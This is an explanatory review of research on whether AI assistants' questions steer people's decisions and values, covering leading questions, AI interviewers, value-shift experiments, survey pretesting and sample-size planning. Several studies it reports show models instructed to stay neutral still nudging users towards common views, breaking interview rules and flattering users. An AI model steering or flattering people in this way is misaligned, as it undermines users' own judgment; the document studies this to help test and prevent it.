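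Some models also asked about things they had already covered. When Qwen 14B was told that repeated information was less valuable, its average score for views close to one the respondent had confirmed fell from .82 to .26 once it could see the earlier exchange. Without that instruction, seeing the exchange made almost no difference (.90 and .89). Qwen 7B scored such views at about .95 or higher either way.

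The scores can depend on wording too. When De Lima and Yang replaced "Yes" with "Valuable" as the positive answer, nine of ten models ranked the views in much the same order as before (correlations above .70), but Gemma's two rankings correlated at only .46. Some of the disagreement between models may therefore come from how they handle a particular answer label.

This simulation was very different from a conversation with Ana. The models chose from ready-made political arguments instead of writing questions, and the respondent's answers were random. The models were also small or mid-sized, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the leading commercial assistants might agree with one another more. The experiment shows that models can differ in what they pursue, but not which of Ana's reasons any of them would choose.

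### Rules for choosing the next question

Designers can write rules for how a model words its questions and which questions it selects. The instructions for Interview-GPT, one of the systems Anugraha and colleagues compared, require that its questions "not guide or predetermine the respondents' answers in any way". It must also avoid suggesting ideas for answers and summarize mainly in the person's own words. MimiTalk's instructions cover depth, topics and asking one question at a time, but don't mention leading questions. It still got few bad grades, so a model may not need an explicit rule to keep most of its wording neutral.

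Requiring neutral wording does not prevent a model from choosing poor questions. In Ivey and colleagues' studies with human participants, Interview-GPT tended to repeat a question when it didn't get a sufficient answer. One participant complained that it was "the sixth time you've asked me the same question".

Tarvirdians and colleagues gave Reflecti-Mate an explicit rule for choosing questions. People first write down their thoughts about a decision without help. A model sorts these into internal thoughts (feelings and values), external thoughts (facts, constraints and other people), experiential thoughts (what has happened before) and anything else. For each category, the system counts the thoughts and the details that explain them. It then chooses whether to broaden or deepen the conversation, using preset probabilities.

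Suppose Ana writes three external thoughts, about the pay, her father's frailty and the cost of a carer, and adds a detail to two of them. She also writes that she would miss him, but mentions nothing from past experience. Her external score is 5 (three thoughts plus two details), her internal score is 1 and her experiential score is 0. The system would broaden the conversation by asking about past experience, her lowest-scoring category, or deepen it by asking about missing her father, because she mentioned that without explaining it.

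The broadening questions come from a list that three researchers reviewed, while the model writes the follow-ups. The system gives lower priority to a thought if earlier questions about it got short answers. The designers want the system to respect a person's choice to leave a subject out.

In the experiment, 128 people facing a major life decision talked to either this adaptive system or a baseline that used the same model, Phi-4 14B. The baseline had the same broad goals but didn't track which kinds of thoughts people had expressed. People who used the baseline ended up with similar profiles, dominated by analytical language such as words about causes and uncertainty. The adaptive system led to more varied profiles and more mixing of analysis, emotion and intuition, and people rated it as better support for reflecting on all three.

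This is evidence from real people that a rule for choosing questions can change what people talk about. But some of the difference comes from how the researchers measured it. They counted past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, and a system that asks about past experience will get answers in the past tense. They also measured people's language, not their decisions.

The rule balances kinds of thought but doesn't balance the options. The system could cover all three categories by asking Ana how she feels about leaving her father, what care he could get and how he managed when she was last away. None of those questions is about the job.

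### When broadening counts as leading

An assistant that helps Ana think more broadly will sometimes have to ask about something she hasn't mentioned. Such a question is leading under Anugraha and colleagues' definition. Ivey and colleagues define leading questions more narrowly, as those that suggest an expected answer, contain an assumption or otherwise steer the person towards a particular response. The table applies both definitions to questions the assistant might ask Ana.

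| Question | If new content and praise count | Under the narrower definition |
|---|---|---|
| "You said the job pays better. How much does that matter to you?" | Not leading | Not leading |
| "What would your father like you to do?" | Leading, because she hasn't mentioned his wishes | Not leading |
| "That's a thoughtful answer. What else matters to you?" | Leading, because it praises her answer | Probably not leading |
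| "How will you cope with the guilt?" | Leading, because it assumes she will feel guilty | Leading, for the same reason |

Training an assistant to score perfectly under the stricter definition would stop it from asking what Ana's father wants. Reflecti-Mate's approach partly avoids this problem, because "Has anything like this happened to you before?" specifies a kind of thought and leaves the content to Ana. But no such question guarantees that she will think of her father's wishes.

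The companies' statements quoted earlier don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's mention of pros and cons implies asking about both sides. Anthropic's rule of thumb about manipulation would probably allow asking what Ana's father wants, but might not allow raising only new reasons to stay.

Developers could therefore count new content separately from presuppositions and praise, which are faults in almost any reflection question. New content is a problem mainly when it keeps favouring one option. If the assistant asks what Ana's father would like, it should be just as ready to ask whether the new employer would let her work from his house one week a month.

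## Does being questioned by a language model change what people think or value?

If the assistant asks about the new employer as readily as about Ana's father, its choice of topics will be fairer, but the conversation could still change her mind. One experiment has tested whether such conversations change people's political opinions, and another has tested whether they change personal values.

### An interview before the question, or after it

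Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 American adults to five groups in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, a preliminary draft. The survey questions were about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally "if certain requirements are met" and raising tariffs on imports.

- One group only rated each policy on a seven-point scale.
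- Another rated each policy and then answered "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- A third rated each policy and then discussed it with an AI interviewer.
- A fourth discussed each policy with the AI interviewer and then rated it.
- The last group only had the interviews.

Near the end of the survey, after questions about personality and politics, everyone rated both policies, most of them for the second time.

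The interviewer had instructions to ask at most three follow-up questions, one at a time, and to avoid leading questions. It was also supposed to find out how strongly people held their opinions and whether counterarguments might change them.

People who had the interview first rated the immigration policy 0.35 points more favourably than people who rated it before any discussion. The average would differ by this much if about one person in three moved up a step, such as from "somewhat agree" to "agree". The estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 0.13 to 0.57 points. Having the interview first made no clear difference on tariffs.

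Some people rated the policies before explaining themselves, so the researchers could compare their first rating with the one at the end of the survey. The table shows how much more their ratings changed than those of people who got no follow-up. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could explain.

| Compared with no follow-up | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who changed their rating after a plain "why?" | 6 points | 3 points* |
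| Extra people who changed their rating after an AI interview | 13 points | 8 points |
| Average move towards the extremes after a plain "why?" | 0.057 steps* | 0.024 steps* |
| Average move towards the extremes after an AI interview | 0.064 steps | 0.045 steps |

The AI interview led more people to change their ratings than the plain question did. The shift towards the extremes was tiny, equivalent to about six people in 100 moving one step outwards on immigration, and the plain question produced nearly the same shift. The researchers had registered the opposite predictions beforehand. They expected people who explained themselves to give more consistent answers, and interviews to make opinions less extreme.

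### Why immigration and not tariffs?

The immigration question, unlike the tariff question, leaves part of the policy unspecified, so people have to imagine what the "certain requirements" are. In two of the interviews that Austin and colleagues reproduce, the interviewer asks which requirements the person has in mind. One person lists work, intentions, family status and the reason for immigrating. The other wants no criminal record and a willingness to go through the proper channels. Someone who has just described an acceptable immigrant may then rate the policy with that immigrant in mind.

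This explanation is based on a handful of transcripts, but if it is right, the interview changed how people understood the question more than it changed their views on immigration. The same could happen to Ana if the assistant asks what care her father would need and then whether she would move "if the right care were in place". She will picture the care she has just described, whether or not she could arrange it.

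People may also have moved in opposite directions on tariffs, leaving no overall effect. Having the interview first moved Democrats further than others towards supporting the immigration policy and further against tariffs. But the 588 comparisons between kinds of people produced only 22 significant results, including these two, and chance alone would produce about 29. The tariff data were also less complete. A "next" button appeared too early, and 16% of those who had the interview first did not finish the tariff part, compared with 3% of those who only gave ratings.

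A language model that checked the transcripts found that the interviewer broke its instructions in about half of them, and in more than 95% of those cases it did so by asking a double-barrelled question. A little over 60% of people answered both parts. The checker also found that the interviewer corrected people in about 6% of interviews and pushed back in about 5%, although many of the cases it counted as pushback were only requests for examples. Open bias is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

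Even so, one person who strongly disagreed with letting undocumented immigrants stay was asked two questions in a row about possible exceptions, and complained afterwards about what the "robot" seemed to want. The researchers read the interviews of this person and three others who complained, and found no bias. But the repetition alone could have given the impression that a particular answer was expected, as it seems to have done with the children who were asked twice about the rows of objects.

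### Is giving reasons enough to change an opinion?

The AI interviews produced an average of 0.75 more reasons about immigration than a plain "why?" question, and 0.63 more about tariffs. But only the immigration ratings changed when the interview came first. Thinking of more reasons doesn't seem to be enough to change a group's average opinion, though individual changes may have cancelled out.

Rating a policy first also affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs talked more about domestic production if they had already rated the policy, and more about protecting jobs if the interview came first. Across both issues, the order made a detectable difference to about nine of 41 reasons, compared with about two expected by chance. An assistant that begins by asking Ana which way she is leaning may therefore get different reasons from one that asks her to talk about the decision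 first. People often look for reasons that support a view they have already stated.

Other evidence suggests that giving reasons has modest effects by itself. Austin and colleagues cite Blumenau's *Does reason-giving affect political attitudes?* (2025) as finding limited effects. In their own experiment, asking a plain "why?" led to about half as many extra changes as the AI interview did on immigration, and fewer than half as many on tariffs. Tim Wilson's experiments, described earlier, give reason not to assume that such changes are improvements.

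An interview can also lead someone who didn't seem to have a position to state one. Among people who rated tariffs neither good nor bad, those asked only "why?" were more likely to write that they didn't know enough to judge than those who also got the AI's follow-up questions. We can't tell from the transcripts whether the follow-up questions uncovered opinions that people already held or led them to form opinions during the interview.

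### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested something closer to an assistant that helps with a decision. They asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas from posts on the discussion site Reddit. One writer had been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner liked where they lived. Another, aged 23, had signed a tenancy agreement two hours away but provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability. A third had to choose between a sports scholarship and studying law to please his stepfather.

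In each of three rounds, participants read a different dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Only the middle round involved AI. Three groups of 50 talked to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash before writing their advice. The remaining 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the dilemma.

The instructions called each model a "thinking partner", named no values for it to promote, and prohibited it from advocating values, recommending an action or settling the dilemma.

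The questionnaire describes people with different values, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. It groups most of the ratings under four headings. Openness to change covers freedom and new experiences, and self-enhancement covers achievement and power. Conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. The researchers combined the average ratings into a score for personal focus:

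(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

The weights reflect the number of items under each heading. A positive score means someone puts personal interests above social ones. If Ana rated all three items on achievement and power one point higher and changed nothing else, her score would rise by 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43.

Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who talked to ChatGPT rose 0.43 points in personal focus, those who talked to Claude rose 0.38 and those who talked to Gemini rose 0.31. These shifts were 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about the size researchers usually get when they deliberately try to change people's reported values. Most of the rise came from self-enhancement, meaning that people described themselves as more ambitious. Their ratings for concern for others hardly fell.

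### How much of the shift disappeared?

By the next round, the differences between the conversation groups and the readers were between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. About a third of this convergence came from the readers, whose personal focus rose by 0.11, while the other groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. With 50 people per group, each difference is uncertain by about 0.26 either way, so half of the original shift could have persisted without being detected.

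The last round also used a new dilemma. Someone who had been thinking about a job offer might now be asked about a tenancy agreement, which would bring different considerations to mind. Rahman and colleagues didn't ask about the earlier dilemma again, so the results can't show whether people's views of it had changed back. Ana, however, will still face the same decision the next day, and she may remember what she said about it each time she thinks about it.

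### Conversation, extra time or extra content?

The models in this experiment asked questions, but they also gave people an account of what mattered before those people had typed anything themselves. Every conversation started with the same message from the participant, which asked for "the main things worth weighing". The typical first reply ranged from 87 words for Gemini to 191 for Claude. An assistant that asked Ana only "What matters most to you in this decision?" might have a different effect.

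The comparison group also read AI-written text, so the experiment tests the effect of having a live conversation, not of using AI. Reading a list of considerations therefore can't by itself explain the difference. But the live models could bring in new points, while the fixed text contained only what was already in the post. People in the conversation groups also spent about four minutes longer on that round, so more time to think could explain part of the shift.

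The researchers suggest that the direction came from the models, because earlier studies have found that commercial models tend to express Western, individualistic values. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, which fits this idea. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had shown that the models' replies emphasized ambition, but they measured the conversations' length and similarity, not how much each reply discussed career compared with family. Perhaps talking through such a dilemma with anyone makes achievement more prominent, and a group that talked to human partners would have tested that.

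The researchers also did not score which option people recommended. They found that the advice shared more words with the participant's own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The overlap, measured as a share of distinct content words, was 5 to 7 percentage points higher. So people used material from the conversation, but nobody knows whether they became more likely to tell the writer to take the job.

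Participants were also advising strangers. This let the researchers give everyone the same dilemmas, but advising someone else tends to make people think more abstractly about what is desirable. Ana knows her father and will have to live with the result. She might resist a model's emphasis because she has more information, or she might talk longer and give the model more chances to influence her.

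### An undirected conversation with a common direction

A third experiment compared an undirected conversation with simply stating one's views. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then spoke for up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o, an older model, which was instructed to discuss the subject without taking a side. Others talked to a version that took one side or the other. A control group only recorded a short statement of their own views.

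Compared with the control group, people moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" after the undirected conversation. They moved 0.96 points in the same direction when the model had instructions to hold that view, and 0.38 points the other way when it had instructions to hold the opposite view.

In the control group, ratings before and after the recording correlated at .94. People can therefore briefly put their views into words without changing them much. The comparison with the conversations isn't exact, because the recordings were short and the conversations averaged about ten minutes.

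The undirected conversation had its largest effect on people who initially thought that feminism had gone too far. If it had only helped them find their own reasons, they should have found support for their view as well as doubts about it. The shift towards one side fits better with the model having influenced them. But the researchers point out that arguments for that side may be more familiar, and that people may have felt some pressure to sound sympathetic to feminism.

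This model, too, did more than ask questions. In 73% of the undirected conversations, it brought in facts, examples or talking points that the person hadn't mentioned, according to a second model that coded the transcripts. So an assistant that hasn't been told to take a side can still supply content that favours one. For example, it might ask Ana about her career and add that people often regret turning down a promotion.

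Other studies have mixed results. Rahman and colleagues cite Wise and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a model told to stay neutral can still shift people's preferences. They also cite Teng and colleagues (2026), who found that neutral five-minute chats didn't change moral judgments. Those chats were about something unrelated, so this finding shows only that chatting with a machine isn't enough on its own to change a judgment.

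Arguing openly doesn't always change people's opinions either. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people debate controversial topics with a chatbot or read a fixed statement. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's position shifted towards theirs. People may be more guarded when they know they are in a debate. But Frantzi and colleagues found a larger shift when their model held a view than when it didn't, so subtle influence isn't always more effective.

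In Jiang and colleagues' debates, personal stories were especially likely to come before a change of position by either the person or the chatbot. Ana's account of her father's fall is such a story. Telling it could affect both her own view and what the assistant says next.

Asking users what they think of an assistant wouldn't reveal much of this influence. In the values experiment, people who liked their model more did not clearly shift more. In the conversations about feminism, people found the model more persuasive when it flattered them or avoided real disagreement, but this had no detectable link with how far their opinions moved.

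### Steering, reflection or a passing thought

At least three explanations are possible when someone thinks differently after a model has questioned them, and each predicts a different pattern of results. The model may have steered the person by choosing what to raise. The conversation may have helped the person think of reasons they already had but hadn't considered together. Or it may have made some considerations more prominent for a while without changing anything else.

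| Explanation | Which way people move | A week later | If they write alone for the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by the model | Mostly the same way, and another way if the model raises other topics | Either lasts or fades | Little of the same shift |
| Better access to their own reasons | Different ways, depending on their reasons | Mostly lasts | A similar change |
| A passing change in what comes to mind | Towards whatever they have just discussed | Mostly fades | Depends on what they write about |

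The sampling model predicts that questioning can steer people even if the change is temporary. The values experiment fits this best, because people moved in a common direction and the difference had largely disappeared by the next task. People also moved in a common direction in the experiment on feminism, which suggests steering, but the researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation.

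None of these experiments fairly tested whether being questioned helps people understand their own reasons. In the survey on immigration and tariffs, people who had the AI interview after their first rating were more likely to change it, but the new rating could reflect either confusion or a better understanding of their reasons. Researchers would have to ask them again later, without another conversation, to find out whether they keep the new rating.

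To separate the explanations, researchers could recruit people facing a choice like Ana's and collect their reasons on two different days. They would then randomly assign each person to one of three activities of equal length. One group would talk to an assistant that only asks questions, and asks equally about both options. Another would talk to an assistant that also suggests considerations. The third would write alone about what matters to them. Right after the activity and again a week later, everyone would say which option they were leaning towards.

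If people change because they have better access to their own reasons, people in all three groups should each move towards the option that most of their earlier reasons favoured, and stay there. If only the people who heard suggestions move in the same direction, the suggestions probably steered them. Repeating the experiment with another model would show whether the direction depends on the model. If people in every group return to their original leanings within a week, the conversation had only changed what was prominent in their minds at the time.

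The change may not last, so the assistant could suggest that Ana wait a day before replying to the company, if the deadline allows. It could then ask which way she is leaning before reminding her of anything she said.

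## How could an assistant's questions be tested?

Asking Ana again a day later might reveal a temporary influence on her, but a developer needs to find such influences before thousands of people encounter them. Survey researchers test a question in two main ways. They ask a few people to talk through their answers, which shows how those people understood the question. They also give different versions to randomly assigned groups, which shows how much the wording changes people's answers, even if nobody notices the effect. An assistant that writes its questions during the conversation needs a different kind of experiment.

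### Talking through an answer

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone a draft question and finds out what they were thinking as they answered. The person may think aloud, or the researcher may ask probing questions. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Cognitive Interviewing* describes the usual sample as small and deliberately chosen. The Duke Initiative on Survey Methodology's *Tipsheet Cognitive Interviews* (2024) suggests plain prompts such as "How did you decide on your answer?"

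Researchers could test "How would your father cope?" on volunteers who face a choice like Ana's. In *Verbal Reports Are Data!*, Conrad, Blair and Tracy recommend probing only when something a person says or does suggests difficulty. The table adapts their approach.

| What the volunteer does | The researcher's probe | What the reply might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent for a while | "You paused there. What were you thinking about?" | Which memories the question brought up |
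| Asks, "Cope with what?" | "If you had to decide for yourself, what would it mean?" | Whether "cope" suggests shopping, loneliness or another fall |
| Says, "He'd be fine. Well, maybe not." | "What made you change your answer?" | Whether the volunteer took the question as a warning |

The researcher could end by asking every volunteer, "Why do you think the assistant asked you that?" If someone answers that the assistant must doubt their father would manage, the question gave an unintended hint. But asking about a motive may lead people to invent one. The researcher should have the assistant ask other volunteers "What would the move mean for your father?" instead, and see whether they mention a hint less often.

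People can report only the influences they are aware of. Conrad and colleagues describe research in which voters' preferences depended largely on how much they had seen of a candidate and on their parents' party, though most voters would probably give other reasons. Ana might likewise say that she is staying because of her promise, without realising that she would have chosen the job if the assistant had asked about it first.

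Tim Wilson's experiments on giving reasons suggest that talking through an answer can also change it. In a 1991 experiment, he and Jonathan Schooler had people rate brands of strawberry jam. People who only rated the jams agreed closely with experts, while those who first wrote down their reasons agreed with them only slightly. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had reviewed many studies in which thinking aloud did no harm, but they thought this held only when people report their thoughts without explaining them.

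Cognitive interviews are especially problematic for testing reflection questions, because the interviewer's prompt, "What's going through your mind?", is a reflection question too. A volunteer who answers it may think about the move differently from someone who talks only to the assistant. The interviews can therefore show how people read a question, but they don't reliably show in which direction it shifts their thinking.

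### How much do the interviews find?

Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, took 60 questions from established surveys and deliberately introduced flaws into each one. Ten interviewers tested the questions on 90 people and found 210 different problems. On average, five interviews found fewer than a quarter of the problems, 20 found half, and 50 found 80%. Small samples were better at finding serious problems than minor ones, but some serious problems came up only in the largest samples.

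They also give a formula for the chance of noticing a problem at least once:

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

Here p is the share of people who have the problem, d is the chance that the researcher notices it when it occurs, and n is the number of interviews. If one person in ten takes the question about coping as a warning, and the researcher notices half of those cases, ten interviews have a 40% chance of revealing the problem. Raising that chance to 90% takes 45 interviews, or about 230 if only one person in 50 takes the question that way.

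Different testers often find fault with different questions. For *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods*, Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2005) had three research organisations test the same 83 questions by expert review, a detailed checklist and cognitive interviews. The organisations reported problems about equally often, but their scores for individual questions correlated at only .34 to .38. The correlation between expert reviews and cognitive interviews was .27. Small samples probably caused some of this disagreement, since each organisation interviewed only three people about each question.

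The checklist flagged 98% of the questions, so it was little help in deciding which ones to fix. An automated judge that counts any new topic as leading could have the same weakness.

The way interviewers probe also affects what they find. In *Cognitive Interviewing*, Conrad summarises a 2009 experiment in which some interviewers probed only about what people had explicitly reported, while others probed whenever they thought it appropriate. The restricted group found fewer possible problems, but judges agreed more about them. Interviewers who went beyond what people had said tended to see problems that most judges did not.

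Still, the judges largely agreed about which questions most needed repair. In *Evaluating Survey Questions*, Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau also found that cognitive interviews agreed considerably with statistical estimates of whether a question measured what it was meant to, although the five methods they compared ranked questions quite differently overall. A developer could therefore use cognitive interviews to find the worst questions, but finding no problems in interviews with ten volunteers would not show that a question is harmless.

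### A question for a whole country

The UK Electoral Commission tests the wording of a referendum question before people vote on it. According to a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th October 2013* (2013), the Commission holds focus groups and one-to-one interviews, asks interested people for their views and consults experts on plain language.

In 2013, a bill before Parliament proposed asking whether the United Kingdom "should be" a member of the European Union. The Irish Times' *Some British voters do not know they are in EU* reported that the Electoral Commission found some voters didn't know the country was already a member. The Commission wanted the question to say "remain" instead, because "should be" could mislead these voters.

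By 2015, the government was proposing "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". The Commission tested this version too and, according to BBC News' *EU referendum*, concluded that people could see the wording as biased towards the status quo. WiredGov's *Electoral Commission recommends change to EU Referendum question* (2015) reports that the Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing "Yes" and "No" with answers that named the two options. The Prime Minister accepted the change, as Freeman reported in *EU vote will not be a yes/no choice* (2015).

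The word "remain" made the country's position clear, but the question was still one-sided, like the assistant's "So family comes first for you, is that right?" The correction fixed one fault but left another in place, which is a good reason to test a corrected version as carefully as the original.

The Commission could learn from focus groups and interviews that a wording seemed biased, but researchers would need a large split-ballot experiment to estimate how many votes it would change.

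### Randomising an assistant that adapts

A developer can run an ordinary split-ballot experiment on anything that every user sees, such as an opening question or a set of buttons.

After the opening, the assistant bases each question on what the person has written, so no two people get quite the same conversation. The developer therefore has to randomise the policy, meaning whatever determines the questions the assistant asks. The table gives three ways to do this.

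| What varies at random | What stays the same | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions) tells it to follow up both options equally | The model and the first topic | The instruction changes what people conclude |
| Whether the assistant first asks about the job or the father | The model and the system prompt | The first topic matters, together with everything that follows from it |
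| Whether people talk to the current model or its replacement | The system prompt and the first topic | The upgrade changes what people conclude, even if nobody intended it to |

The researchers should compare everyone assigned to each policy, whatever happened later in the conversation. Suppose the assistant opens by asking about the father, and some people change the subject to the job. If the researchers left out these people because they resisted the question, the two groups would no longer be alike.

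This comparison measures the combined effect of a policy but doesn't show which question caused it. If two system prompts lead to different decisions, researchers can search the transcripts for topics that came up more often under one of them, then test the most likely cause by randomising that topic alone.

Both policies should also be ones the developer would be willing to use. Comparing a balanced assistant with a deliberately slanted one can show that steering is possible, but not whether the choice between two reasonable designs affects users. Because participants are making real decisions, they should know beforehand that the assistant's approach varies.

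### What should researchers measure?

Researchers can most easily ask people which way they are leaning right after the conversation ends. They also need to follow up later, because the test for undue influence described at the start depends on what people eventually conclude and whether they would mind how they reached that conclusion.

For Ana, they would record whether she took the job and when she decided. A few weeks later, they would ask whether she would make the same choice again, without reminding her of the conversation. If people under one policy change their minds much more often, its questions may have led them to decide too quickly. But sticking with a decision doesn't prove it was good, because someone who has already moved house has a reason to defend the choice.

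Researchers could find out whether people would mind by showing them both versions and the results. They might tell Ana that 55% of people leaned towards moving when the assistant asked about the job first, compared with 50% when it asked about the father first, then ask which version she would have wanted and whether she objects to the one she got. If people in both groups prefer the same version, the developer should probably use it. If each group prefers the version it got, that may only be because it is familiar.

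The pollster Survation did something similar in September 2015, when it told people about the old wording of the referendum question and asked what they thought of the new one. What UK Thinks' *What do you think of the new wording from the Electoral Commission* (2015) reports that 40% approved, 12% disapproved and 44% did neither. Survation had no result to show them that the wording changed people's answers. Many people may be just as indifferent to the order of an assistant's questions, at least until they learn that it changes some people's answers.

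### How many people would it take?

The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ difference²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. When people split about evenly on a yes-or-no question, the variance of their answers is 0.25. To detect a difference between 50% and 55%, each group therefore needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,570 people.

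| True difference | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% against 60% | About 390 |
| 50% against 55% | About 1,570 |
| 50% against 52% | About 9,800 |
| 50% against 50.5% | About 157,000 |
| 0.4 standard deviations on a rating scale | About 100 |

The half-point difference is the effect on final decisions in the earlier example of a million users. Researchers outside the companies could hardly run an experiment of that size. A company could run the 5-point test much more easily, since the sample of conversations Anthropic analysed included about 9,600 requests for guidance about work and careers.

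A test with a hundred people per group can reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but that is a large difference. If leanings follow a bell curve and half of people favour moving, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 66%. Most of the wording and order effects in the recent large surveys were much smaller.

Many of the chatbot studies described earlier had only 20 to 50 people in each group. With 40 people per group, an experiment would detect a true 10-point difference only about one time in seven. Even if the two groups' results were identical, the true difference could be as large as 22 points in either direction. A report of "no significant effect" from a study this small is therefore almost no evidence that the assistant's questions are neutral.

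Small studies that find a significant effect will often exaggerate its size, as the famous survey experiments did. With 40 people in each group, only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more is statistically significant, so a study of that size can detect a smaller effect only by overestimating it.

Researchers can use a smaller sample if they ask people to rate their leaning on a scale before and after the conversation. If the two ratings would correlate at .7 without any influence from the assistant, adjusting for the first one cuts the required sample by about half. Researchers should collect the first rating several days before the conversation, because someone who has just stated a leaning may try to stay consistent with it.

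### Can language models stand in for the users?

Finding more than 3,000 people who face a real choice is slow and expensive, so a developer might have language models play the users instead. Kim and Cho (2026) tested this kind of substitute in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model EXAONE each answer a media survey as about 8,000 invented Koreans. Running the full panel with Gemini cost about $25.

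The simulated answers were cheap but inaccurate. The simulated share of people using services such as social networks or generative AI differed from the real survey's by an average of 14 to 19 percentage points. For groups defined by age and sex, the models were less accurate than assuming every group matched the national average.

The simulated people were also very sensitive to wording. The survey asked about short-form video as an "OTT service", a term that Koreans associate with subscription streaming such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho replaced the term with the names YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share who said they used short-form video rose from 32% to 77% with Gemini and from 53% to 81% with EXAONE. But many of EXAONE's replies were unusable, so the true rise with EXAONE could be as small as 11 points.

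Question order also affected the answers. When Gemini answered the survey's 36 questions in random order instead of the usual one, reported use of short-form video rose from 33% to 60%. Repeated runs in the usual order differed by less than 3 points for every service, so the rise was not just random variation.

The study shows that the models are sensitive to wording, but it doesn't show that people would react the same way, because nobody gave the two wordings to random groups of real Koreans. People may have read the original question less literally than the models did, since 73% of real YouTube users said they used short-form video despite the odd term, compared with 43% of Gemini's simulated users and 59% of EXAONE's. Kim and Cho also cite Tjuatja and colleagues, who found that models respond to changes in wording differently from humans.

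A simulated test could therefore flag a harmless question, or approve one that would sway real people. It could also look more reliable than it is, because a model that reproduces the famous result about Communist reporters may have learned it from a textbook. A fairer check would use experiments whose results are not yet public, and see whether the wordings that change simulated users' answers most also change people's answers most.

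Kim and Cho used part of the real survey to correct the simulated answers, which greatly reduced the errors. But once they had between 250 and 860 real answers, depending on the model, estimates from the real answers alone were at least as accurate. They were estimating how many people use a service, so the threshold could be different for testing the effect of an assistant's wording.

Simulated users are more useful for finding out what an assistant asks. In the comparison of five AI interviewers described earlier, the number of leading questions in simulated interviews closely tracked the number in interviews with people. A developer could have a model play Ana in 1,000 conversations, mentioning the job and her father equally, and count how often the assistant asks about each one first. If it starts with her father in 900 of them, that question order would be a good candidate for a randomised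 experiment with real people.
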